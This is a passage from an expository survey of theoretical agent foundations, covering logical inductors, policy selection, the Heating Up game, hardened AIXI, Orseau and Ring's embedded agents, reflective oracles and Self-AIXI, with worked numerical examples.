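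The inductor's estimates of its later beliefs are more useful for planning. Write ℙ<sub>n</sub>(φ) for its probability of a statement φ on day n, and 𝔼<sub>n</sub> for its expectation on that day. For any sequence of statements φ<sub>n</sub> that is easy to write down, and a suitable later day f(n),

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)\approx\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\big]$$

and the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. An inductor that expects its probability to rise to 0.9 on average should therefore already be close to 0.9. It can still expect to change its mind. If it now gives a statement a probability of 0.4 and expects to settle the question tomorrow, it can expect a probability of 1 with a chance of 0.4 and a probability of 0 otherwise. The formula for the value of a computation needs predictions of this kind.

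A related theorem offers a partial way around Löb's obstacle. Roughly, the inductor gives φ a probability of at least 95 per cent, conditional on later considering φ more than 95 per cent likely. The theorem's threshold is gradual rather than sharp, because the inductor should not trust its later beliefs about statements like the one above. Garrabrant and colleagues note that formal proof systems can't have the strongest forms of self-trust. The inductor needs only a high probability that its later beliefs will be accurate. This trust covers only beliefs, so a planner would still have to show that its successor will act well on them.

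### No date for a good answer

All these guarantees hold only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal". They don't give an exact figure because the running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists possible traders and prices.

They also prove that no program can calculate how long to wait, for much the same reason that no program can tell when guesses at AIXI's actions have settled. If a program could calculate, for any provable statement and any ε, a day after which the price stays above 1 − ε, you could use it to decide whether any given statement is provable, which no program can do.

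The algorithm also can't concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision, because it spreads its effort over all of logic and has no way to judge which computation to do next. Garrabrant and colleagues speculate that another program could allocate the computing time, consulting a partly trained inductor and sometimes training it further. That program would need its own stopping rule.

### Choosing a policy early

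Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes a way for an agent to combine short and long thinking. The agent runs a logical inductor for f(n) days, where f(n) is much smaller than n, and chooses a policy. It then runs the inductor until day n and lets the policy decide how to use the results. In simplified form,

$$\text{policy}=\arg\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{f(n)}\big[U\mid\text{policy}=p\big],\qquad \text{action}=\text{policy}(\mathbb{P}_n)$$

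where U is the utility of the outcome and ℙ<sub>n</sub> contains all the prices on day n. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n and n is a million, the agent chooses its policy after about 20 days.

Choosing early can help an agent when someone else is predicting its choice. Suppose a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind an open box containing $1,000. An agent with more computing time than the predictor can work out what the predictor did. It then treats the contents as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor expects this and leaves the closed box empty. But if the agent chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to reproduce that choice, it can decide to leave the $1,000 and get the million.

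More thought can also lead an agent to refuse a good bet. Suppose a reliable predictor will pay you $10,000 if a remote digit of π is even, but only if you would have paid $100 had it been odd. Before you know the digit, accepting has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. If you first work out that the digit is odd, paying only loses you $100. An agent that chooses its policy before it can calculate the digit accepts the bet and pays if the digit turns out to be odd.

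#### How early?

If the agent chooses too early, its beliefs may still be erratic, and if it chooses too late, it may already know the prediction or the digit. Demski does not prove a rule for finding the right moment and calls the method "a dirty trick". If f grows more slowly, the method covers more cases like the bet on π, but the agent takes longer to reach sensible policies.

In the comments on the post, Richard Ngo suggested using an earlier stage to decide how the early stage should choose. Martín Soto replied that extra stages don't remove the tradeoff, because to know which information to ignore, an agent must either have thought about it already or be lucky in its initial beliefs. *Predictable Exploration*, another post about early beliefs guiding later ones, suggests that a policy based on a few key beliefs could still be useful, but leaves open how to choose them.

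Policy selection also requires the designer to set n, the total amount of thinking. Once the agent has chosen a policy, it can't think longer about whether to switch. Demski considers this unsatisfying, although the chosen policy might be sophisticated enough to copy the behaviour of better ones.

#### A bridge that Löb's theorem closes

The method includes occasional random experiments, so an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill eventually learns to take the $10. These experiments don't help in a problem called Troll Bridge. Staying put is worth 5 and crossing a bridge is worth 10, unless the agent crosses as an experiment, in which case a troll blows up the bridge and crossing is worth 0.

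Suppose the agent could prove, when choosing its policy, that crossing is worth 0. It would then choose to stay and would cross only as an experiment, so crossing would be worth 0. A proof that crossing is worth 0 would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing is worth 0, so it never deliberately crosses.

Choosing the policy earlier only delays this result. As long as f(n) keeps growing, the agent eventually has enough time to find the proof. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it, asking what would happen if a trader with 90 per cent of the initial weight favoured crossing. Demski expected that trader to lose its influence once the theorem prover showed that crossing was bad, but agreed that the argument needed checking.

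### Is there a practical theory of logical uncertainty?

Wyeth (2025) doubts that this line of work will soon lead to a practical theory. Its best proposals outperform all methods that run in polynomial time, but they take exponential time. When n is 100, for example, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>. Wyeth expects such a theory to be hard to find because it would depend on much of computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require.

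Wyeth sees more promise in infra-Bayesianism, which looks for algorithms with proven guarantees instead of assigning probabilities to unfinished computations. But a guarantee for one algorithm may reveal little about a more capable agent that has found better algorithms.

Wyeth also tried to use AIXI for metareasoning by having it send a few bits of advice to a limited reasoner. This did not succeed because an agent with AIXI's computing power does not need to save computation. A complete theory of limited agents would have to identify something like the best program for a given machine, which Wyeth regards as close to solving AI itself. Wyeth therefore asked instead how an agent with unlimited computing power should act when it is part of its world, which may be an easier question.

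## What goes wrong when thinking changes the world being planned for?

In the windy grid and the intensive care ward, the world changed while the planner was thinking, but the thinking didn't cause the change. A real computer also gives off heat as it works, and its memory holds a program that someone could read or damage. These side effects can change an agent's rewards, but AIXI's formula doesn't account for them.

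### The Heating Up game

Soares illustrates the problem with a box of ten prizes, each worth 1. An agent can take a single prize, or it can crack the box and take all ten. To crack the box, it has to reverse a hash, a function that scrambles a text into a short code. Calculating the code from the text is easy, but recovering the text from the code takes an enormous number of guesses. The box also contains a thermometer, and if the thermometer detects too much heat from the agent, the box destroys all the prizes and the agent gets 0 whatever it does next.

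| How the agent chooses | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Decides at once | Take one prize | 1 |
| Tries to reverse the hash, overheats and gives up | Take one prize | 0 |
| Reverses the hash but overheats | Crack the box | 0 |
| Reverses the hash without overheating | Crack the box | 10 |

The first two agents take the same action and receive different rewards. No environment AIXI considers can reproduce this, because each of its hypotheses is a program that computes the percepts from the agent's actions alone and so gives both agents the same reward. A hypothesis could treat the box as random, but the agent would then attribute to chance something it might be able to control.

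Soares criticizes a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter based on AIXI. The measure scores an agent by its total reward in every computable environment, with more weight on simple ones. None of those environments contains the Heating Up game, so an agent can have a very high score and still be bad at the game. To score an agent at this game, you would have to find the agent inside its world and work out what it could have done differently, which depends on its hardware as well as its program. For example, on a computer that cools quickly, an agent might reverse the hash in short bursts without overheating.

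AIXItl can't do this because it runs all its candidate programs in every cycle, so taking one prize produces as much heat as cracking the box. If that is too much for the thermometer, AIXItl gets 0 every time it plays. Experience doesn't help, because none of its actions reduces the workload. A tiny program that takes one prize and then shuts down would get 1. This doesn't contradict AIXItl's optimality theorem, which assumes that rewards depend only on what a program outputs.

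In a version of the game with two robots, Rob and Omega, Omega can use Rob's heat to guess what Rob may be planning. If both cooperate, each gets 2. Rob can also exploit Omega, which gives Rob 3 and Omega 0, but working out how takes a long computation that heats Rob up. If Omega defects, both get 1. Omega can't see Rob's plans directly, so it defects whenever Rob heats up. Rob should therefore cooperate without thinking hard, but a Rob that runs AIXItl is always hot, so Omega defects and Rob gets 1.

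One suggested solution is for Rob to stay hot all the time, so that its temperature reveals nothing. Suppose Rob exploits Omega in a fraction q of the rounds. Omega averages 2(1 − q) if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it does better to cooperate as long as q is below ½, and Rob then averages 2 + q. But this works only if Omega can change its rule. If Omega always defects against a hot opponent, Rob has to stay cool.

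### Is heat just another output?

Critics replied that the agent's definition could include heat. A designer could count it as one of the agent's outputs, or give the agent a thermometer and let it learn which actions lead to a high reading. Soares accepted that an agent with a high Legg–Hutter score might win the game if it had a heat channel.

Neither change is enough for AIXItl. With a thermometer, it could learn that it is hot, but it still couldn't run fewer programs. Counting heat as an output creates a different problem, because AIXI's formula assumes that the agent can choose any combination of outputs. The best combination in the Heating Up game is to crack the box and stay cool, which is worth 10. If the hardware can't reverse the hash without overheating, the agent will choose this combination and get 0, even though it could have got 1 by taking one prize.

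Wyeth considers the game a poor example. An approximation of AIXI that controls which computations run on its hardware would learn their effects, including heat. Such an agent needs an action that changes how much it computes, like the "no operation" action of Lin and colleagues. Wyeth thinks an agent without that control faces an unfair problem, though with enough experience it could still predict that it will heat up. The answer therefore depends on which parts of the machine count as the agent and which as its environment.

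### Actions the agent did not choose

Wyeth suggests changing the game so that the heat damages the agent's own hardware and makes it take actions it didn't intend. AIXI would not learn to predict this, because it plans its future actions instead of predicting them. Samuel Alexander proposed a simpler example, a robot that cleans up after a nuclear disaster. Radiation in some rooms can flip bits in the robot's memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

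Suppose the robot earns 10 for carrying a container of waste out of a room and loses 50 if it drops the container. In one room, radiation makes it drop the container half the time. Each visit is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 50 = −20 on average, so the robot should stay out and get 0. But its record of past actions includes both carrying the container and dropping it, from which it correctly learns that carrying earns 10 and dropping loses 50. It plans to carry the container next time, expects to earn 10, and goes in again. It doesn't treat its past drops as evidence that it will drop the container again, just as a player who takes over a video game from a clumsy friend doesn't expect to repeat the friend's mistakes.

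#### Hardened AIXI

Wyeth describes the fault with an "action corruption function" f, which gives the probability that the hardware carries out action a′ when the agent has chosen a. This probability may also depend on earlier actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter's remedy, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI, is to ignore the record of what the hardware did. In every cycle, the agent works out again what it would have chosen at each point in the past:

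$$a^*_k=\text{AIXI}(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{k-1}e_{k-1})$$

It then combines these intended actions with the percepts it actually received. In the robot's new record, it chose to carry the container on every visit, earning 10 about half the time and losing 50 the other half. It therefore expects −20 from another visit and stays out.

This works because the fault has become part of the environment. If μ is the real environment, μ<sub>f</sub> is an environment that first changes the agent's choices according to f and then responds as μ would. Hardened AIXI with faulty hardware in μ has the same expected reward as ordinary AIXI with perfect hardware in μ<sub>f</sub>. If μ and f are computable, μ<sub>f</sub> is among AIXI's hypotheses, so the agent can learn about the fault as it would learn any other rule of its world.

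The remedy also bears on an old worry that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. Hutter has long doubted that it would, because people believed for centuries that their minds were separate from their bodies and mostly avoided destroying themselves. Critics answer that pain protects people, and that those who can't feel it often injure themselves badly. A designer could give AIXI a negative reward for damage to serve the same purpose. If engineers briefly and harmlessly disturbed its hardware in various ways, hardened AIXI could also learn how physical events change its actions, and predict that a falling anvil would change them permanently. The engineers would have to keep it away from anvils until then.

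Hardened AIXI still can't regulate its own thinking. The function f depends on the agent's actions and percepts, not on how long it computed, so the agent can learn to avoid a radioactive room but can't decide to think less in a hot one. It also assumes that the agent can work out its past choices exactly. A practical version could only approximate them. If it later got a faster computer, it might find that its earlier choices were poor and treat them as hardware faults. It might then conclude that more computing power protects it from such faults, though nobody has proved that it would. (Wyeth's later self-reflective AIXI, which predicts its own actions, can learn about such faults without reconstructing its choices.)

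### A robot that has to rewrite itself

Soares also designed a game that AIXItl can't win with any amount of training. The game lasts five steps on a grid of two cells. Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1, and Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. Rob's score is the value of everything that robots in the left cell are holding at the end.

Omega will swap its cargo for Rob's only if it can be sure that Rob will keep its side of the bargain. Omega can't simulate a program as large as AIXItl, so it reads the first eight registers of Rob's memory. It agrees only if they contain a specific short program that drops Rob's cargo on the next step and does nothing else. To get the $100, Rob has to move right, load this program into those registers, drop the $1, pick up the $100 and carry it home. After the drop, Rob can load a different program for the last two steps.

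A small program written for the game wins every time, but AIXItl never wins, even if the game repeats forever and Rob keeps its memory between rounds. AIXItl controls only the register that holds Rob's next action, and no action changes the registers that hold AIXItl's own code. So although AIXItl can promise to make the trade, and even make it, it can't give Omega the required proof.

#### What each side conceded

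This example started a long argument online. Some critics proposed connecting AIXItl's output to its program registers so that it could rewrite itself. Soares replied that after the first rewrite the machine might no longer be AIXItl, so Hutter's theorems would no longer apply to it, and that it might not even have a model of its environment. Other critics agreed that such a machine would probably rewrite itself into something useless before it had learned enough to be careful.

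One critic suggested a safer arrangement in which AIXItl would write a temporary program, the robot would run it for a while, and the machine would then restore AIXItl from a backup. The temporary program would have to always stop and leave the backup untouched. AIXItl could then win the game, because it would see each action as programming a robot. The critic conceded that AIXItl still wouldn't understand that it could die, and that a stricter Omega might refuse to trade with a robot that kept a backup. Soares accepted that a modified AIXItl might do well, but considered this a backwards way to study agents that change themselves.

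Another critic blamed the wiring between AIXItl and the robot and pointed out that people can't turn their brains into a fixed list of commands either. Soares answered that we shouldn't accept a weakness in an ideal agent just because humans share it.

The longest dispute was about what AIXI can learn. A critic argued that some of AIXI's hypotheses simulate the whole physical world, including a robot that behaves almost exactly like AIXI, so AIXI could discover that it is such a robot. But even in these hypotheses, the robot's next action comes from AIXI's formula, not from the simulated physics. If something cuts the simulated computer in half, the formula still supplies the next action. The critic eventually accepted that this was the boundary between agent and world that Soares had described. Soares said AIXI could notice that the contents of its memory chips match its calculations, but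 it would not pay a penny to protect them from a cosmic ray.

Soares agreed that a computable approximation of AIXI's method of learning would be one of the best ways to model a world from the inside. But he argued that AIXItl, once it is part of the world, is no longer at least as good as every program with the same limits on length and time. The game supports his argument, because a much smaller program wins it. The game doesn't show how often an AIXItl with a body would fail at ordinary tasks, where nobody inspects its registers.

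### Putting the agent's code in the world

Orseau and Ring had already proposed a more radical solution in 2012. They redefined the agent rather than repairing AIXI, in two steps they call space embedding and space-time embedding.

Space embedding moves the agent's code and memory into the environment. In each cycle, the agent's current program outputs a proposed replacement for itself. The environment uses this proposal to produce the program that runs next, which may be the proposed one, an altered version or something useless. The agent no longer needs separate channels for actions and percepts, because the environment can read and write the agent's memory directly.

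An agent of this kind can make the commitment Omega requires. It can also predict, for example, that its engineers will give it better code or new sensors. Orseau and Ring point out that AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine can't make such predictions even in principle. A Gödel machine could accept new code from outside if the code came with a proof that it was an improvement, but this covers only changes the machine approves.

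An environment that can read an agent's code can also single that agent out. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. AIXI's framework excludes such environments because it lets rewards depend on an agent's actions but not on its code.

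In this first step, a separate machine with unlimited computing power still runs the agent's program and returns the result immediately, so thinking takes no time and produces no heat. The environment could read the agent's code, work out how much heat an ordinary computer would produce by running it, and set the reward accordingly. But that would be a rule added to the environment, not an effect of the computation itself.

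### Letting the world run the agent

Space-time embedding removes the separate machine, so the environment runs the agent's program as well as storing it. The designer chooses an initial program π<sub>1</sub> of at most l bits and puts it into the world. After that, the laws of the world determine everything that happens to it. The best initial program is

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{l}}V(\pi_1)$$

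where Π<sup>l</sup> is the set of programs of up to l bits, and the value V is defined by

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here π<sub>t</sub> is the state of the agent's part of the world at step t, π<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the sequence of its earlier states, and π<sub>1:t</sub> is that sequence with π<sub>t</sub> added. The probability of each next state, ρ, describes the designer's beliefs about how the world works. The utility u measures how good the history is on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ<sub>t</sub> is the weight given to step t. The value of a history is the weighted utility at the next step plus the value of continuing from there, averaged over everything that could happen next.

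AIXI's formula has a maximum in every cycle because the agent chooses again each time, whereas this definition has only one, which picks the initial program. The world computes any later choice the agent makes, so ρ already accounts for it. Orseau and Ring say that only whoever writes the initial program makes a genuine choice, and that even the programmers are part of the world.

How much the agent can compute before something happens depends on the world and the computer in it, so the definition doesn't need a separate limit on thinking time, such as AIXItl's t or the fixed interval in Russell's bounded optimality. The agent might act to improve that computer. The definition still needs l, the limit on the initial program's length, because without it the best initial program might be infinitely long. This limit applies only at the start, so the agent can grow later. For a real project,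 l is the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write.

The Heating Up game fits this definition without any special rule. Suppose a designer compares three programs and, for simplicity, counts only the prizes. The first takes a single prize at once and gets 1. The second tries to reverse the hash at full speed, overheats and gets 0. The third works in short bursts and gets 10 if the computer cools quickly enough, and 0 otherwise. If the probability of fast enough cooling under ρ is 0.3, the third program is worth 3 on average and is the best choice. If the probability is below 0.1, the designer should choose the first program.

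| | AIXI | Space embedding | Space-time embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent's code is | Outside the world | In the world | In the world |
| What runs the code | A separate machine | A separate machine with unlimited power | The world |
| Can the world change the code? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can thinking heat up the world? | No | Only through an added rule | Yes |

Orseau and Ring's definition also avoids the problem of a planner that has to predict itself, because its equation scores every possible initial program by its results and picks the best one. That program may model itself in detail, roughly, or not at all.

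#### Survival in the Game of Life

Orseau and Ring illustrate the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. The agent's initial program is a square of cells. If l is 10,000, for example, the designer can set every cell in a 100 × 100 square, and the cells around it may be in any state.

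Part of the square is a pattern called the agent's "heart". The utility is 1 as long as the heart survives and 0 afterwards, so the best initial square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest. The main danger is gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid and can destroy the heart if they hit it. A large enough square could contain structures that detect gliders and get out of their way.

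The agent thinks using the same changing cells that carry the gliders towards it. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so an agent that detects one 20 cells away along a diagonal has 80 steps to respond. A calculation that takes 100 steps would finish too late, however good its answer. The 80-step limit follows from the rules of the grid, so nobody has to set it separately.

The example also shows how hard it is to say what the agent is. After the first step, its cells interact with the cells around them, and the boundary between the two may disappear. The heart may drift out of the original square. A designer could even choose a utility that counts the live cells on the whole grid, and then nothing would mark off one part of the grid as the agent. Orseau and Ring think their definition makes it possible to discuss new questions about an agent's boundary, identity and death.

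#### Does the definition help anyone build an agent?

The equation takes ρ as given. Soares objects that ρ must already describe our beliefs about the world, so the equation does little to explain how an agent inside the world should learn about it. AIXI at least comes with a prior over all computable environments. A similar prior for embedded agents would have to cover worlds that contain the agent, and Soares points out that nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a world to contain a given program. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that they "greatly lack insight" into ρ. They also accept that for AI with a narrow task, their definition may be a step backward from Russell's, because it makes the agent's actions harder to identify and reason about.

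Even with a known ρ, the designer would have to compare up to about 2<sup>l</sup> initial programs and predict what the world would do to each. As with bounded optimality, the designer does this before the agent starts, but the search is at least as daunting as the one AIXItl performs.

Wyeth and Hutter agree that space-time embedding seems to capture all the problems of being part of the world, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. In the Game of Life, for example, a block of four live cells never changes if nothing touches it, so if the heart is such a block and the rest of the grid is empty, the heart survives forever. A square containing only the block is then an optimal agent under the equation, although it never learns, plans or computes anything.

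## Do reflective oracles and self-predicting versions of AIXI solve the problem?

Unlike Orseau and Ring's equation, AIXI comes with a prior, but none of the worlds in it contains AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Giving the hypotheses more computing power doesn't help by itself. If they could use a halting oracle, an agent planning over all of them would need a stronger oracle to predict them, so none of its hypotheses would contain the agent either.

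### An oracle for questions about its own users

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, broke this pattern with an oracle that can answer questions about the machines that consult it. These machines are ordinary programs with two extra instructions: they can toss a coin with any chosen bias, and they can consult the oracle O. A question consists of a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. If M always finishes and outputs either 0 or 1, a reflective oracle must satisfy

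$$\Pr(M=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=1,\qquad \Pr(M=1)<p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=0$$

If the probability is exactly p, either answer is allowed, and the oracle may choose between them at random.

Now let M be a program that queries the oracle on whether M will output 1 with probability above ½, then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer. If the oracle returns 1 with probability x, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were above ½, M would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would always have to return 0, which would make x equal to 0. If x were below ½, the oracle would always have to return 1, which would make x equal to 1. Only x = ½ is consistent, because M then outputs 1 exactly half the time and the oracle is allowed to return either answer. If the query used 0.3 instead of ½, the oracle would have to return 1 with probability 0.7, so that M output 1 with probability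 0.3.

If a program does whatever the oracle predicts, the oracle could always answer 1, always answer 0 or toss a fair coin, so there is more than one reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that at least one exists, but they don't construct it.

Although the oracle only answers yes or no, a program can use it to measure a probability. The program asks whether the probability is above ½, then above ¼ or ¾ depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow the probability to a range of about 0.001. The program never runs the program it is asking about. A planner that predicts itself this way avoids the contradiction T ≥ T + 1, which arose because the planner had to simulate its whole run.

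If a program outputs 1 half the time, outputs 0 a fifth of the time and otherwise runs for ever, a reflective oracle treats the probability of a 1 as some number between 0.5 and 0.8. Joint AIXI failed to learn the copying rule because some of the probability was lost to programs that stopped printing. With a reflective oracle no probability is lost, and Wyeth points out that the standard convergence theorems then apply.

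### Choosing an action with one question

An agent can use the oracle to make decisions too. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1, with expected utilities u<sub>0</sub> and u<sub>1</sub> between 0 and 1. It writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1-u_0+1}{2}$$

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than ½. The answer is the agent's action. In an example from Fallenstein and colleagues, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. If these are worth 0.8 and 0.6 to the agent, E outputs 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20.

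If the two utilities are equal, the probability is exactly ½ and the oracle may give either answer, which is fine because the two actions are equally good. This handles the ties that make exact AIXI harder to compute than a nearly optimal version. With more than two actions, the agent compares each new one with the best so far.

The example looks like the choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, but Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent already has a program for working out what would happen if someone outside replaced its output with each action. That assumption, not the oracle, makes the example easy. The agent that took the $5 had to derive the consequences of its actions from its own code.

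The agent's world can include other agents that use the same oracle. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the oracle led the first player to show heads 60 per cent of the time. The second player would do better with tails, so the oracle would have to make it show tails every time. But then the first player would do better with tails too, which contradicts the 60 per cent. The only consistent solution is for both to show heads half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it.

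### AIXI among its own hypotheses

Suppose AIXI's hypotheses are all the programs that can consult a particular reflective oracle. Programs with the same oracle can compute a suitable mixture of these hypotheses and plan optimally with it. The resulting agent, reflective AIXI, is therefore no harder to compute than its hypotheses, some of which describe worlds that contain other agents like it.

Game theorists had been looking for something similar since 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn about each other in a repeated game. If each player assigns positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, and plays its best response given its beliefs, the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer called this probability a grain of truth. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses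 of players who believe their opponents use strategies from that class.

It is easy to find small classes of strategies that contain their own best responses. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, consider every strategy of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". A player who expects an opponent from this class does best with a strategy that is also in the class. But if you add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be in the class. Meulemans and colleagues explain that adding the missing response doesn't solve the problem, because it changes what the players believe, which changes their best responses again.

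In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) used a reflective oracle to construct a class that needs no such additions. It contains every computable policy and the best responses for every prior whose weights a program can approach from below, such as the universal prior.

A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good behaviour when the players also have to learn the rules of the game. One wrong action may cause a permanent loss, so a cautious agent may never try the action that would correct its beliefs. Leike and colleagues therefore used agents that explore more because they plan by Thompson sampling. In any computable game, the probability that such an agent plays a nearly best response approaches 1.

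Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which players know the game and don't explore artificially. They found that the 2016 paper had not correctly stated or proved a solution. They also answered an objection by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, who had shown in 2001 that learning fails in games like Matching Pennies if you change the payoffs by tiny random amounts. These changes remove exact ties, so a rational player has no reason to randomise, and anyone who learns to predict a player that doesn't randomise can exploit it.

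The reply is that the new class doesn't allow such arbitrary changes, and that the oracle can create exact ties. The oracle fills in the missing probabilities of programs that never finish, and there is enough freedom in how it does this to make two actions equally good. This makes the result consistent, but it also makes the players' success depend on the oracle they share. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that separate players would share one. They consider the assumption sensible for a single agent that predicts itself, and expect the convergence results to hold even if the real environment never uses the oracle.

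### Approximating the oracle

Leike and colleagues also proved that some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce guesses that approach their answers. The program lists all possible questions. At stage k, it looks for a table that gives the probability of a yes to each of the first k questions, as a multiple of 2<sup>−k</sup>. It tests a table by running the programs in those questions for k steps and checking whether the results contradict it. It then looks for a more precise table that agrees with the current one and covers one more question.

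The number of tables is finite at each stage but grows very quickly. At stage 3, each of the 3 questions has 9 possible entries, which makes 729 tables. At stage 10, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> tables.

No program can calculate a reflective oracle's answers outright. If one could, another program could calculate the oracle's answer to a question about its own output, without consulting the oracle, and then output the opposite. Because that program would use no randomness, the oracle would have to give a definite answer about it, and that answer would be wrong. By a similar argument, Leike and colleagues show that a reflective oracle can't serve as a halting oracle, because its random answers hide too much information.

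The approximation's guesses eventually become good, but no program can compute, for every question, a stage after which the guess will no longer change. The same is true of AIXI's actions.

### Learning what you are about to do

Reflective AIXI still searches through all its possible future actions after every percept. Programs like AlphaZero and its successor MuZero save some of this effort by training a network to predict the moves their search will choose. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) takes this idea to its extreme with Self-AIXI, an agent that chooses only its next action and predicts its later ones.

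Self-AIXI has two mixtures. The first, ξ, covers environments and plays the same role as in AIXI. The second, ζ, covers policies that the agent might be following, and gives more weight to those that have predicted its past actions well. After the history h, the agent takes the action

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where Q is the expected reward from taking action a now and then behaving as ζ predicts, in the environment that ξ predicts. AIXI's formula has a maximum in every future cycle, but this one has a maximum only in the present cycle.

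Suppose Self-AIXI plays the game with two doors repeatedly. It has two hypotheses about what it does after looking: it always opens the door where it saw the prize, or it opens a door at random. If the hypotheses start with equal weights, it expects to open the right door 75 per cent of the time after looking, so looking is worth 0.75 and waiting is worth 0.5. It therefore looks, and then opens the right door because that is the best action at that point. Each correct choice doubles the odds of the first hypothesis. After five games looking is worth about 0.985, and the value keeps approaching 1. AIXI calculates a value of 1 from the start because it plans the second action in advance.

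The exact formula still takes far too much computation to use, because it averages over every possible future and relies on mixtures that no program can compute exactly. Catt and colleagues list Self-AIXI as impractical. Self-AIXI's advantage is that an agent can usually estimate the value of its own habitual behaviour more easily than the value of the best possible behaviour. In their experiments, a scaled-down version did better than a scaled-down AIXI in three environments and equally well in two others.

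### The assumption behind the convergence theorem

Catt and colleagues' main theorem concerns the difference between the best possible value and the value of continuing as Self-AIXI, both judged by the agent's own beliefs. For every environment μ among its hypotheses,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi_S}\big[V^*_\xi(h_{<t})-V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h_{<t})\big]\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

where h<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the history before cycle t and the average is over the histories that Self-AIXI produces in μ. In the long run, Self-AIXI should therefore do about as well as AIXI would from the same point, according to the agent's beliefs.

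The proof requires the class of policies to contain Self-AIXI. Catt and colleagues gave no example of such a class, but Wyeth and colleagues later used a reflective oracle to supply one.

The proof also requires a condition that Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy" and Wyeth calls "reasonable off-policy". Write Δ(h) for the gap between the best possible value after history h and the value of behaving as ζ predicts. From some cycle onwards, the following must hold:

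$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\sum_e \xi(e\mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)\Big]\le(1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big],\qquad 1+\alpha<\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

On the left, a is the action that leads to the largest gap, while on the right it is the action the agent takes. If each cycle of delay multiplies rewards by γ = 0.95, the gap on the left can be at most about 5 per cent larger than the one on the right. So the agent's predictions about itself can't be much worse after actions it avoids than after actions it takes.

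The strong swimmer who won't jump into the water violates this condition. With the earlier numbers, the best possible value in the water is 10, but the agent expects −10.2 because it thinks it might sink, so the gap is 20.2. On land, the best plan is to jump now and swim in the next cycle, which is worth 9.5 after discounting. The agent has learned that it stays put and expects 0, so the gap is 9.5. The condition would limit the gap in the water to about 10. Staying on land doesn't reduce the gap in the water, because the agent never observes itself swimming.

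Catt and colleagues conjectured that their condition holds except in a few exotic cases. Wyeth objects that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. Meulemans and colleagues report that a version of it fails for universal mixtures that predict both actions and percepts. The theorem may be correct, but no universal agent is known to satisfy its condition.

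### One mixture for the agent and its world

Self-AIXI learns about itself only from its actions and about its environment only from its percepts. Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI uses a single mixture ξ of programs that predict the whole history. The programs can consult a reflective oracle, so unlike joint AIXI, the agent is sure to be among its own hypotheses. It also plans only one step ahead:

$$a_t\in\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\;\Big|\;h_{<t}\,a\Big]$$

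where γ<sub>i</sub> is the weight of the reward in cycle i. With a reflective oracle, combining or separating the mixtures makes surprisingly little difference. Wyeth argues that the probabilities from one approach are always within a constant factor of those from the other. Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of its world, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't.

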